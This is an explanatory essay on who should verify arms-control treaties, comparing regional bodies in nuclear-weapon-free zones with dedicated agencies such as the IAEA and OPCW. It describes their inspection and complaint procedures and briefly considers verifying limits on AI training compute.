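# Who should verify a treaty: regional organisations or a dedicated agency, from nuclear-weapon-free zones to limits on AI training

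## What a treaty verifier does, and which bodies can be given the job

Treaty verifiers collect and assess information to judge whether a state is keeping its obligations under a treaty. They include inspectors who count missiles at a base, accountants who audit the books of a uranium plant, and analysts who search seismic records for signs of a nuclear test. Governments want verification most when they give up or limit a weapon, because a rival that cheats may leave them exposed. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that states verify because they don't trust each other, and that verification may eventually build some trust.

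The negotiators of a treaty have to decide who will verify it. They can give the job to an existing organisation, often a regional one such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) or the African Union, create a new agency, or have the treaty's members send their own officials to inspect each other's sites. Most of the experience with all three options comes from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

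### Four tasks under one word

Caughley, in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, a survey for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, divides verification into three steps: monitoring what a party does, analysing evidence of a possible breach, and determining whether a breach has occurred. Enforcement comes afterwards, but people who say that an agency "will verify" a treaty often mean all four. Treating them as separate tasks is more useful, since each calls for different people and a treaty can assign each to a different body.

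Gathering information takes inspectors with access to sites, and equipment such as cameras and satellites. Technical judgement takes specialists, who decide, for instance, whether the uranium particles on a swab fit the operator's account of what was done in a building. A compliance finding is a formal decision on whether a party has kept its obligations, usually made by diplomats voting on behalf of their governments. Enforcement is the response to a finding of non-compliance, such as referral to the UN Security Council or sanctions.

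Deciding whether a state has complied with a treaty takes more than technical judgement. No verification system offers certainty, and Mayhew and colleagues treat "sufficient confidence" as a political standard that the parties negotiate. Caughley cites the arms-control scholar Jozef Goldblat's account of a disagreement over how much cheating a system has to catch. According to Goldblat, most people accept that some breaches will go undetected, as long as they are too small to matter, while others regard any breach as intolerable, whatever its military significance. Governments that disagree on this can vote differently on the same inspection report.

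The tasks can be split between different bodies, as they are under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which every member except five recognised nuclear powers renounces nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants, and the agency's specialists evaluate what they bring back. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 governments, then decides whether a state has complied. It found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and Syria in 2011. Carlson, who used to run Australia's safeguards office and chaired the IAEA's advisory group on safeguards, reviewed past cases in *Nuclear Verification in a Middle East WMD Free Zone* (2021) and concluded that the IAEA is not an enforcement agency and depends on the Security Council for support.

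Other treaties divide the work differently. Africa is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, a region whose states have banned nuclear weapons from their territory by treaty. A regional commission there can ask for an inspection, which IAEA inspectors carry out. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council, which may investigate. The UN Secretary-General can also send a team to the site of an alleged chemical or biological attack and report the facts to all member states. The team gathers and judges the information, but no one is responsible for making a compliance finding.

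The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles, left verification almost entirely to the two governments. Each gathered its own information and drew its own conclusions, and a joint commission met to discuss complaints. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating and the commission could not resolve the dispute. Mayhew and colleagues put much of the blame on the parties for not making full use of the commission while they could still have handled the matter quietly. That may be right, but a commission in which both sides must agree cannot find against either, and no other body had the authority to do so.

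A proposal for the IAEA to verify a treaty also has to specify who votes on the evidence and who acts on the vote.

### Who sends the inspectors

In party-on-party inspection, officials from one treaty party inspect another. The United States and Russia worked this way for decades. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that capped their long-range nuclear forces and has since expired, each side could make ten inspections a year focused on sites with deployed weapons and eight more at sites with only non-deployed ones. More than two countries can also use this model. In the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed quotas for the inspections each state could conduct and those it had to accept. A separate quota covered challenge inspections, in which a suspected site is inspected at another party's request. Governments supplement these inspections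 with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence.

Inspection between two nuclear powers is manageable and reciprocal, and it involves fewer political complications than inspection among many states. Mayhew and colleagues record these advantages from a workshop of 25 diplomats, military experts and officials. Participants from states without nuclear weapons objected that everyone outside the arrangement has to take the two powers at their word. That is a serious complaint for states that gave up nuclear weapons partly because others promised to disarm.

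A second model is the dedicated agency, which governments create to verify one treaty or one technology. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has its own organisation, though the treaty is not yet in force. Inspectors work for the agency, not for their home governments. Mayhew and colleagues see another advantage in such an agency's broad mandate. The OPCW's members and staff can take up any question about the chemical weapons treaty, whereas many questions about the NPT fall outside the IAEA's remit and go to the NPT's periodic review conferences.

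Delegated verification means that a treaty assigns the work to an organisation that already exists. The IAEA opened in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT, and later took on the treaty's inspections. The NPT contains the political promise and obliges each member without nuclear weapons to sign a separate agreement with the IAEA that sets out the inspections. Caughley reports Carlson's argument that this arrangement keeps political matters apart from technical ones and lets governments overhaul the inspections without renegotiating the treaty. Governments overhauled the inspections this way in 1997. The drawback is that the IAEA's rights in a country depend on which agreements that country has signed.

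Negotiators can also put off choosing a verifier. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which the UN adopted in 2017, provides for an international authority to verify the elimination of a member's arsenal. Its parties have yet to designate one, though many people assume that the IAEA will get the job.

### Existing or new, regional or global

Caughley expects the choice of institution for nuclear disarmament to come down to setting up a new organisation or co-opting an existing one. People also often ask whether a regional organisation or a dedicated agency should do the work. A regional organisation usually means a standing body of states from one part of the world. Such a body can easily be a dedicated agency too, so the question combines two separate choices, who belongs to the body and what it is for.

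| | Regional | Global |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing body** | ASEAN, for the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Southeast Asia | IAEA, for the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| **New body** | OPANAL, for the nuclear-weapon-free zone in Latin America and the Caribbean | OPCW, for the Chemical Weapons Convention |

OPANAL is both a regional body and a dedicated agency, because Latin American governments created it under the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco solely to look after their zone. ASEAN fits its category less neatly, because the 1995 Southeast Asian treaty formally created new bodies, a Commission and an Executive Committee. But the Commission brings together essentially the same governments that already meet in ASEAN, and it has no inspectorate of its own.

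The table sorts organisations but doesn't show who does which task. In both regional cells, IAEA inspectors carry out the inspections. According to Caughley, regional bodies in the zones oversee how the IAEA applies its inspections and can authorise a challenge inspection, which the IAEA then carries out. Some regional bodies do employ their own inspectors, including Euratom in the European Union and the joint agency of Argentina and Brazil.

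Keeping the two choices apart also makes the arguments clearer. One might prefer a regional body because neighbours know each other and have the most to lose from each other's cheating, or an existing body because it already has staff, offices and a budget. These reasons can favour different bodies, since a new regional inspectorate would start without staff and the IAEA, which has them, is not regional.

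### How IAEA safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. All the regional nuclear-weapon-free zones rely on them, and they are the most developed example of delegated verification.

Verification starts with a declaration by the state. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of every member without nuclear weapons, a state accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. It reports to the IAEA what material it holds and how its facilities are designed, and keeps those reports up to date. Inspectors then compare the reports with the operator's records and with what they measure on site.

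Material accounting is much like stocktaking in a warehouse. The basic sum is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, takes in 200 and ships out 150. It should have 550 left. If the inspectors measure 549, one kilogram is unaccounted for. Weighing and sampling are never exact, so specialists have to decide whether the difference is within measurement error or suggests that someone has removed material. Seals and cameras help inspectors tell whether anyone has opened or moved a container between visits, which saves measuring everything again. The aim is to detect a diversion in time for other states to respond, and to deter it by making early detection likely.

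In a routine inspection under a comprehensive agreement, IAEA inspectors may visit only the "strategic points" through which nuclear material should flow. The agency can call for a special inspection if it cannot do its job with the information the state provides.

These checks test whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material exists in the stated amounts and places, but not whether it is complete. The fuel plant's books may balance exactly while a second plant, which the state never declared, enriches uranium elsewhere.

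For their first two decades, NPT safeguards concentrated on what states had declared. According to Carlson, the system's designers recognised that a state might hide a plant, but they thought other governments would find it through national technical means and tell the IAEA, which could then investigate. This failed in Iraq, where both the inspectors and the intelligence services missed a secret weapons programme that came to light in 1991. In 1992 the IAEA's Board affirmed that the agency had both the right and the obligation to check that declarations are complete.

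In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the model for the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the agency wider access so that it can look for undeclared nuclear activity. A state that signs one must report on more of its nuclear work, including research, the manufacture of certain equipment and exports. Inspectors can visit a wider range of places, but they cannot go anywhere at any time, and Carlson finds that some governments still misunderstand this. When the agency wants access to settle an inconsistency, the state first gets a chance to explain, and it can restrict what inspectors see to protect sensitive information. By the end of 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force.

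The Additional Protocol changes what the IAEA can conclude at the end of each year. For a state with only a comprehensive agreement, the agency can report at most that all *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, and a full evaluation has found no sign of hidden material or activity, the agency can report that *all* nuclear material did, which it calls the broader conclusion. Until that evaluation is finished, the state gets the narrower wording. A state can also lose the broader conclusion, as Libya did for 2019, when the IAEA could not verify what Libya had told it about nuclear material at one location.

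States with very little nuclear material can have a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the procedures in a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The original version, from 1974, suspended inspections too, which left the IAEA unable to check whether a state still qualified. The Board revised the text in 2005 to restore some of the agency's powers, but some states have kept the old version.

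Completeness is harder to check than correctness because it depends so much on access and on the state's cooperation. South Africa is the most favourable case. After it dismantled its nuclear weapons, it let IAEA inspectors go to any place at any time, provided they had a reason, and they used that access to reconstruct the history of the programme. Few governments will offer as much. Under the chemical weapons treaty, OPCW inspectors routinely visit declared sites but do not search for undeclared ones. A party that suspects a hidden site has to request a challenge inspection. The OPCW therefore gathers the evidence on whether declarations are correct, but the parties have to supply the first evidence that a declaration is incomplete.

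### Credibility, cost and coverage

Any candidate for the job has to pass three tests, one of which is credibility. A verifier is credible if the states that must act on its findings believe them. This takes technical ability, but Carlson adds that the parties must also perceive the verification as effective, or they will not fully commit to the treaty. A technically excellent inspectorate may still convince nobody if the governments that vote on its reports never vote against a friendly state. Credibility also matters to states that have kept their promises, because they need others to believe the verifier when it finds that they complied.

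Verification costs money to set up and run, and inspections disrupt work at the sites. All IAEA members share the agency's costs, whereas the members of a regional system would have to pay for it themselves. Carlson warns that a single suspected violation can be expensive. Iran alone took up about 15 per cent of the IAEA's worldwide safeguards effort when he was writing. Mayhew and colleagues give cost as the main reason why the United States and Russia let their 1991 arms treaty, START I, lapse in 2009 and negotiated New START, which has lighter inspections, to replace it.

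A verifier's coverage consists of the states it reaches and the activities it can examine in them. All but a handful of states belong to the NPT, but its coverage of activities is weaker in the places where they matter most. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian facilities to offer for inspection. Israel, which has not joined, accepts safeguards only at one research reactor and its associated facilities. A regional zone can cover every state in its region but not the outside neighbour that worries them most.

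These tests conflict. Broader and more frequent inspections improve coverage and usually credibility, but they cost more, and governments with secrets to protect will resist them. The right balance depends on what the treaty limits and what would happen if someone cheated.

### Limits on AI training

The choice of verifier for limits on AI training is still open. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A treaty could set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a developer must declare a training run, open it to inspection or not carry it out at all. No treaty in force does this, so governments have not yet assigned any of the four tasks and could still choose any option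 in the table. As with other treaties, a declaration could be correct but incomplete, for example if a government reported accurately on ten data centres and left out an eleventh.

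## The case for using a regional organisation

About 120 of the world's 195 or so states have excluded nuclear weapons from their territory, nearly all through treaties with their neighbours. People who want regional organisations to do more verification draw largely on that experience. Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse (2026) make the fullest recent case for this view in *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order*, a study for the Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk. They consulted officials from every nuclear-weapon-free zone and concluded that the zones work mainly as a form of regional security governance. They argue that, as arms control between the great powers weakens, the zones are among the last surviving binding limits on nuclear weapons.

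Dean, Jaworek and Melamed (2026) make a similar argument in *Amplifying Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Leadership*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They want governments to give regional institutions the resources to coordinate each zone and deal with outside powers. In both studies the regional bodies work alongside the IAEA. Roscini (2014), in *International law, nuclear weapon-free zones and the proposed zone free of weapons*, records that Israel has always wanted a larger regional role than this in a Middle East zone, with regional verification by national inspectors working alone or together with the IAEA. Arab governments would rather leave the work to the IAEA.

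### Why neighbours might be better placed

Supporters argue first that governments consent more readily to verification by a regional organisation. Governments dislike foreign inspectors, especially when the rules seem to come from states that keep nuclear weapons for themselves, whereas a zone treaty comes from the region's own governments. African governments announced in 1964, four years before the NPT, that they were ready to renounce nuclear weapons by treaty, partly because France had been testing bombs in the Algerian Sahara.

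One argument for regional organisations is that governments will accept more rules if they write the rules themselves, and the nuclear-weapon-free zones offer some support for this. The five Central Asian states made the Additional Protocol compulsory, which no other zone treaty does. African states banned armed attacks on nuclear plants in their zone. They also made research on nuclear explosives a violation in itself, which was new, according to a State Department analysis printed in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols I and II to the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* (2011). But the Central Asian states agreed to admit inspectors from the IAEA, not from each other. Their treaty is therefore good evidence that neighbours will adopt strict rules together, but much weaker evidence that they would let each other inspect their laboratories.

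A regional organisation also saves governments from setting up a new body, since it already has members, an office and rules for meetings. Pacific governments gave the administration of their 1985 treaty to the director of the South Pacific Bureau for Economic Cooperation, and the secretariat of the Pacific Islands Forum now does this work. In Southeast Asia, ASEAN acts in practice as the secretariat for the nuclear-weapon-free zone. Samuel and colleagues also see a political benefit in the Pacific, where leaders already meet in the Forum and can discuss nuclear questions together with environmental damage and regional security, rather than leaving the treaty to separate technical meetings.

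All this depends on the region having a suitable organisation. Roscini points out that the Middle East has none, because the Arab League leaves out both Israel and Iran.

Neighbours also know which dangers they face. Pacific islanders had lived with nuclear testing and its contamination, and their governments included a ban on dumping radioactive waste at sea in their treaty. In Africa the worry was South Africa, which revealed in March 1993 that it had built and then dismantled six nuclear devices. The African treaty's drafters, some of them South African, responded with an article that requires a state to declare any capability to make nuclear explosives and destroy any devices it has made. The state must let both the IAEA and the zone's own commission verify the destruction. According to the U.S. Senate document, the older Latin American and Pacific treaties have no similar article.

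A regional body may be most useful before anyone has made an accusation. Latin American officials told Samuel and colleagues that any member can raise a concern at OPANAL's regular meetings, or sooner if the matter is urgent, and governments often take a nuclear question there first. Asking an awkward question at a routine meeting carries little risk for the government asking it, whereas putting the same question to the IAEA's Board, which can report a state to the Security Council, comes close to an accusation. The Latin American and African treaties also protect these conversations by forbidding recipients of a state's information from sharing it without that state's consent.

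It is hard to check how often this works, because doubts that neighbours settle quietly leave little trace. Samuel and colleagues relied mainly on consultations with people who work in the zones or with them, and Samuel is a former special envoy of the African commission. In Southeast Asia, their respondents named one test of the zone, around 2010, when there were concerns that Myanmar might be interested in nuclear capabilities. They judged that the treaty had held. Myanmar stayed free of nuclear weapons, but it also belonged to the NPT, so we can't tell from the outcome alone how much the regional treaty contributed.

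### What the five treaties assign to regional bodies

In 1975 the UN General Assembly included an international system of verification in its definition of a nuclear-weapon-free zone, but did not specify who should run it. The negotiators of all five zone treaties gave routine inspection to the IAEA. The *1985 South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1985) requires each party to have a safeguards agreement equivalent to the NPT's in force within eighteen months of joining. The *1996 African Nuclear Weapon Free Zone Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996) sets the same deadline. The amended *Treaty of Tlatelolco* (OPANAL, 2002) gives Latin American states 180 days from ratification to begin negotiating an agreement with the IAEA, and normally eighteen months after that to bring it into force.

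IAEA safeguards cover nuclear material, but zone treaties, as Roscini explains, also forbid other things, above all the stationing of nuclear weapons by a foreign power. A state could pass every IAEA audit of its reactors while an ally kept warheads at a base on its soil, because the warheads would not be part of the state's declared material. The treaties mostly leave it to regional bodies to check for such weapons.

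| Zone | Who receives reports | Who inspects routinely | Who can set off a special inspection | Who decides, and by what vote | Where a breach goes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Latin America and the Caribbean** (Tlatelolco, 1967) | OPANAL and the IAEA, twice a year | IAEA | OPANAL's Council may ask the IAEA, at any party's request | OPANAL's General Conference, by two-thirds | The UN and the Organization of American States |
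| **South Pacific** (Rarotonga, 1985) | Head of the Forum's secretariat, after any significant event | IAEA | Consultative Committee of all parties | Consultative Committee, by consensus or failing that two-thirds | Pacific Islands Forum |
| **Southeast Asia** (Bangkok, 1995) | The zone's Commission and Executive Committee | IAEA | Any party may request one | Commission of ASEAN foreign ministers | The IAEA and the UN |
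| **Africa** (Pelindaba, 1996) | African Commission on Nuclear Energy (AFCONE), once a year | IAEA | AFCONE may ask the IAEA | AFCONE, under its own rules of procedure | African Union, which may go to the Security Council |
| **Central Asia** (Semipalatinsk, 2006) | No standing body; the parties review compliance at a yearly meeting | IAEA | No regional procedure | Yearly meeting, by consensus | The treaty names no UN body |

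The duty to report varies by region. A Latin American government must state every six months that nothing prohibited has happened on its territory. An African government files a yearly account of its nuclear activities and attaches the IAEA's latest conclusions about the country. A Pacific government reports only a "significant event" affecting the treaty, and the secretariat passes the report to the other parties. A Pacific government that cheats can therefore stay silent, just as a compliant one with nothing to report would, whereas a Latin American government that cheats must submit a false statement twice a year. None of these reports proves anything by itself, but a false statement gives the other parties a specific claim to challenge.

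If a Latin American state has doubts about another, it can ask OPANAL's Secretary General to seek an explanation. The Council, whose five members serve four-year terms, must authorise the request, and the state that receives it must cooperate promptly and fully. The Council can then ask the IAEA for a special inspection. OPANAL could once send its own inspectors, but the parties gave that power to the IAEA alone in 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists. After an inspection, the Secretary General obtains what the IAEA's Director General has told the IAEA's Board and passes it to the Council, which sends it to every party.

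According to Roscini, a party to the Latin American or Southeast Asian treaty can itself request an inspection, while under the African and Pacific treaties only the regional organ can start one. The difference is smaller in practice for Latin America, where a party's request still needs a majority in the Council before it reaches the IAEA. A suspicious government in Latin America, Africa or the Pacific therefore has to persuade some of its neighbours first. This discourages frivolous complaints, but it also gives those neighbours a chance to protect a friendly government.

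The number of neighbours needed to reach a decision depends on the voting rules. The Pacific committee seeks consensus but, if that fails, can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. With fourteen parties, a quorum is seven, so five governments could carry a decision. AFCONE has twelve members, elected for three years, and the treaty left them to adopt their own rules. In Central Asia, the yearly meeting decides by consensus, so a state under suspicion can block a decision about itself.

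No regional body has its own enforcement mechanism. At most it can make recommendations and refer the matter to a larger organisation. Even without a referral, the Security Council can take up a violation under the UN Charter, and the IAEA's Board can report a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. Both powers apply in Central Asia too, although the treaty there doesn't mention the UN's role.

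Regional bodies therefore gather little information beyond the reports they collect. They handle complaints and the political questions of whether a doubt justifies an inspection, whether the inspectors' findings amount to a breach, and who should be told.

### A complaint in Africa, day by day

The African treaty sets out the stages of a complaint in the most detail and specifies a number of days for the early ones. A party that believes its neighbour is storing a foreign nuclear weapon must raise the matter with that neighbour before going to AFCONE. AFCONE is based in Pretoria and, according to the United Nations' *Treaty of Pelindaba*, serves as the African Union's specialised agency for nuclear activities.

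Suppose a state raises its suspicion with its neighbour on 1 March. The neighbour has thirty days, until 31 March, to explain itself and resolve the matter. The two governments can agree on technical visits during this period, so the suspicious state may get to see the site without involving an outside body. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the suspicious state, it can take the matter to AFCONE, which must give the neighbour another forty-five days to explain. If AFCONE receives the complaint on 31 March, that period ends on 15 May.

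AFCONE now considers whether the complaint has enough substance to justify an inspection. If it thinks so, it may ask the IAEA to inspect as soon as possible, and may send its own representatives along. At least seventy-five days have passed since the first approach, and from this point the treaty sets no deadlines. AFCONE holds one ordinary session a year, so it would probably have to call an extraordinary one.

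AFCONE can only ask the IAEA to inspect. The IAEA can refuse, because the treaty binds the African states that joined it and not the agency. AFCONE might also request something outside the IAEA's usual work, such as a search for a finished weapon in a country where the agency normally audits reactor fuel. The treaty allows AFCONE to set up its own inspection mechanism, which would end its dependence on the IAEA, but AFCONE would need money and specialists to run it.

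Once an inspection begins, the accused state must give the inspectors "full and free access" to all the information and places they consider relevant, which is wider access than the Additional Protocol offers. The state can send its own officials with the inspectors, provided they don't delay the inspectors' work. The IAEA then reports the facts and its conclusions to AFCONE in writing. AFCONE decides whether the state is in breach and informs all the parties.

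If AFCONE finds a breach, or finds that the state obstructed the procedure, the parties hold an extraordinary session. They can make recommendations to the state and to the African Union, which has replaced the Organization of African Unity named in the treaty. The African Union may then refer the case to the Security Council. AFCONE pays for the procedure, but it can charge a complainant that has abused the process.

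The timetable works well when a complaint rests on a misunderstanding, because an honest government gets two chances to explain itself, the first in private, before any inspector sets out. But 75 days also give a dishonest government plenty of time to prepare. That matters less for a uranium plant, which is hard to move or clean up in that time, and the IAEA can seek a special inspection under its own safeguards agreement without waiting for AFCONE. A stored warhead is easy to move, and safeguards don't cover that kind of violation, so the slow regional procedure is weakest in one of the cases where the zone most needs it.

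### How the zones' institutions looked in 2026

Two assessments published in April 2026 examined whether the regional bodies can do the work the treaties give them. Dean and colleagues drew on a year of consultations, including workshops in Latin America and Africa. They found that most zones lack robust structures for governing themselves and carrying out their treaties, and that policymakers have become less aware of the zones. They recommend strengthening OPANAL and AFCONE and setting up secretariats in the zones that have none. They also want each zone to assess its risks and its readiness to deal with them, perhaps with a simulated crisis. A simulation seems sensible, since the African procedure has many steps and is best practised before it is needed.

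Samuel and colleagues reviewed each zone in turn and found that OPANAL performed best. It has a permanent secretariat and regular meetings, and its staff have been able to take on new work, such as disarmament education, without anyone reopening the treaty. Samuel and colleagues believe that this continuity has made observing the legal ban a habit in the region.

AFCONE has a wider mandate than OPANAL and fewer means to carry it out. Its secretariat dates only from 2015, and respondents described a persistent shortage of staff. The national contacts who send in reports may work for a foreign ministry, a nuclear regulator, a science ministry or a university, so the reports differ in focus and quality. AFCONE needs more resources before it can check them independently on the ground. Many member governments also have only a limited understanding of what AFCONE is supposed to do. This could undermine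 the complaint procedure more than the lack of money, because a government is unlikely to take a suspicion to a body it barely knows.

AFCONE also has no settled way to deal with outside states whose conduct affects the zone. The hardest case is Diego Garcia, an island in the Chagos Archipelago with a large American military base. The treaty's map includes the archipelago, with a note that leaves the question of sovereignty open. The United States took the position in the State Department analysis that the island was under British sovereignty and that the treaty did not apply to American operations there. An African state that suspected a violation on the island would have no agreed procedure for examining it.

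The Pacific and Southeast Asian zones have no treaty secretariat of their own. Respondents in the Pacific said the zone hardly figures in political life except when meetings take place, and several wanted more structured follow-up. The parties have been working on updated procedures and clearer rules for the Consultative Committee. Samuel and colleagues regard this work as the most realistic way to strengthen the treaty without creating a new agency. In Southeast Asia, ASEAN's chair rotates every year, so a different government takes over the talks with the five recognised nuclear powers, along with the rest of ASEAN's agenda. None of the five has signed the protocol in which it would promise not to use nuclear weapons against the zone, partly because of this yearly handover and partly because the nuclear powers object to the zone's reach over the surrounding seas.

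Central Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone has no secretariat, and the region has no organisation that could provide one. The five governments have kept the zone working by consulting often and agreeing on the treaty's purpose, but they have had trouble finding and checking documents they had already signed. Kazakhstan has at times proposed a small coordinating unit. The five have not agreed on one, partly because of the cost and partly because they are unsure how it would fit with Kyrgyzstan's role as the treaty's depositary, the state that holds its official documents.

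From these comparisons, Samuel and colleagues list the minimum that any zone needs: a recognisable focal point, regular meetings where members can raise concerns, a way to preserve institutional memory, the ability to deal with outside powers, and a link between the treaty and safeguards practice. The list doesn't include inspectors or any capacity to analyse technical evidence, so a body could meet every requirement and still be unable to tell whether a swab from a suspect building pointed to secret enrichment.

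### Thin capacity and the supporters' reply

The main objection to relying on regional organisations follows from these findings. A body that struggles to collect comparable reports from its own members is unlikely to find a hidden plant, and a government planning to cheat would know this. Making the treaty part of a larger organisation doesn't solve the problem, because ministers who meet to discuss trade and fisheries have little time for a technical dispute about uranium.

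Supporters reply that regional bodies don't have to do this work themselves. The IAEA supplies the inspectors, and the region supplies the political setting in which governments accept them and respond to what they find. Supporters see the missing capacity as mostly administrative and inexpensive to provide. Samuel and colleagues favour modest additions to institutions that governments already use, and think an imposed design or a duplicate agency would be harder to sustain. Dean and colleagues suggest bringing in non-governmental experts where a zone cannot afford its own.

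Central Asia is the best example for this reply. Its zone has the lightest institutions of the five but unusually demanding inspections, because the Additional Protocol is compulsory. Samuel and colleagues report that respondents considered the zone credible and serious for that reason. Roscini, looking only at what the region itself contributes, calls its treaty the weakest of the five. These judgements are compatible and together suggest that the zone gets its technical strength from the IAEA. This is a good defence of the zone treaties, but it gives less support to the idea that a regional organisation should be the verifier.

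The reply is also less convincing when the evidence is disputed. AFCONE needs only a handful of staff to pass a request to the IAEA. But if the inspectors' samples are ambiguous and the state denies everything, AFCONE must decide under the treaty whether there was a breach. To provide the expertise this requires, the drafters asked for commissioners with knowledge of the subject and wanted states with advanced nuclear programmes among the twelve members. That gives AFCONE some technical judgement, supplied by governments, but it still depends heavily on the quality of the IAEA's report. A regional body with so few specialists can do its part only if it can call on an existing, competent inspectorate.

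## The case for a dedicated verification agency

A regional body in one of the five nuclear-weapon-free zones has to ask the IAEA for inspectors and wait for their report. Supporters of dedicated agencies prefer a single organisation that receives declarations, employs inspectors, arranges laboratory work and reports to a council of the treaty's own members. The fullest examples are the OPCW, which has verified the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The test-ban treaty is not in force, so only the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission exists, but it already runs a worldwide monitoring network from Vienna.

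### One treaty, one inspectorate

One argument for a dedicated agency is that it needs only one set of arrangements with each party. Two governments can arrange to inspect each other, but the chemical weapons treaty has 193 parties, which form 18,528 pairs (193 × 192 ÷ 2), and nobody could negotiate and schedule mutual inspections for them all. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) draw on arms control records to make this argument in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, and add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated.

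One advantage of a dedicated agency over inspection by neighbours is neutrality. If a neighbour's officials report a hidden weapons store, the accused government can dismiss the report as part of an old border dispute. That is harder when the inspectors come from several continents and their agency also inspects the accuser. An accused government may still reject the findings, as Syria did when OPCW investigators concluded that its forces had used chemical weapons, but it has to challenge the evidence or the whole agency rather than just a rival. The IAEA is equally removed from regional disputes, though, so neutrality is a reason to prefer global inspectors but not, by itself, to create new ones.

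A single agency can also hold every party to the same standard. The zones' reporting duties differ so much that their records are hard to compare. Parties to the chemical treaty all declare the same categories of site, and unlike the NPT, the treaty makes no exception for great powers. Samples go to independent laboratories that the OPCW designates. Each laboratory must take part in regular proficiency tests to keep its designation, according to the *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for students from the World Federation of United Nations Associations. A government is more likely to accept an intrusive inspection if it knows its rivals face the same one.

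A dedicated agency can employ its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments. The OPCW has about 100, all international civil servants who specialise in one subject. The UN created the Special Commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to verify that Iraq was giving up its chemical and biological weapons and its banned missiles. *Fit for Purpose* (Patton, Philippe and Mian, 2019) reports that UNSCOM had to start work quickly and relied mainly on people whom governments supplied. The United States used it as cover for surveillance and did not share the results with it. Some inspectors carried concealed scanners and recorders into Iraqi sites to capture security communications, which the United States, Britain and Israel helped to decrypt.

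A narrow mandate doesn't guarantee a dedicated agency's independence, as UNSCOM showed. A permanent staff on the agency's own payroll does more to protect that independence, but it takes time to build and can be hard to keep. The OPCW limits inspectors to seven years' service, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame this rule for a loss of expertise.

### How the OPCW inspects

According to *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW has three organs: a Conference of all parties, a smaller Executive Council of governments, and a Technical Secretariat that carries out inspections under a Director-General. The Council's forty-one members serve in rotation, according to the Denver Journal of International Law & Policy.

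Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention begins with declarations. Each party must list any chemical weapons and related facilities that it has or has had since 1946. It must also declare industrial sites that work with chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules, or with certain other organic chemicals. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use. *Fundamental Provisions*, published by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, explains that the treaty sets threshold amounts for each type of chemical, and sites that handle less do not have to be declared.

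Inspectors then check the declarations on site. The treaty's article on *Chemical weapons* sets the strictest rules for places where a party stores or destroys its weapons, requiring systematic inspections and on-site monitoring instruments. Inspectors also make routine visits to declared industrial sites to confirm that the declarations are accurate. The Denver Journal reports more than 5,000 inspections in 86 countries over the OPCW's first 17 years. During that time, inspectors monitored 96 declared weapons facilities and oversaw the destruction of 43 and the conversion of 22 to peaceful purposes.

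Routine inspection can't find a site that nobody has declared, so the treaty entitles each party to demand a challenge inspection of any place on another party's territory. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* encourages parties to talk first, and a government that receives a request for an explanation has ten days to answer. But a party can send an inspection request without waiting for that answer. The request goes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time, with the information that prompted the concern.

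The Director-General checks that the request is in order and starts preparing a team. The suspected state must receive the request at least twelve hours before the team reaches its border. Meanwhile the Council can stop the inspection, but its discussions may not delay the team. Once the inspectors arrive, the state must give them enough access to the site to establish the facts. It may shield sensitive equipment and confidential information unrelated to the treaty. If it offers less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to settle the question.

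The government that made the request can ask to send an observer. If the inspected state refuses, the refusal goes into the final report, along with the facts and an assessment of how well the state cooperated. Every party receives the report. The Council considers whether anyone has broken the treaty and can recommend action to the Conference.

The dedicated agency has a clear advantage in speed, since a drum of nerve agent is much harder to move in twelve hours than in the seventy-five days that the African zone's procedure allows. This advantage comes from both the treaty's deadlines and a staff that can travel without another organisation's consent.

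### How the test-ban organisation works

Verifying the test ban requires a different method because the parties have no stocks or plants to declare under it. Each party promises not to carry out a nuclear explosion anywhere, so the verifier has to watch the whole planet for one.

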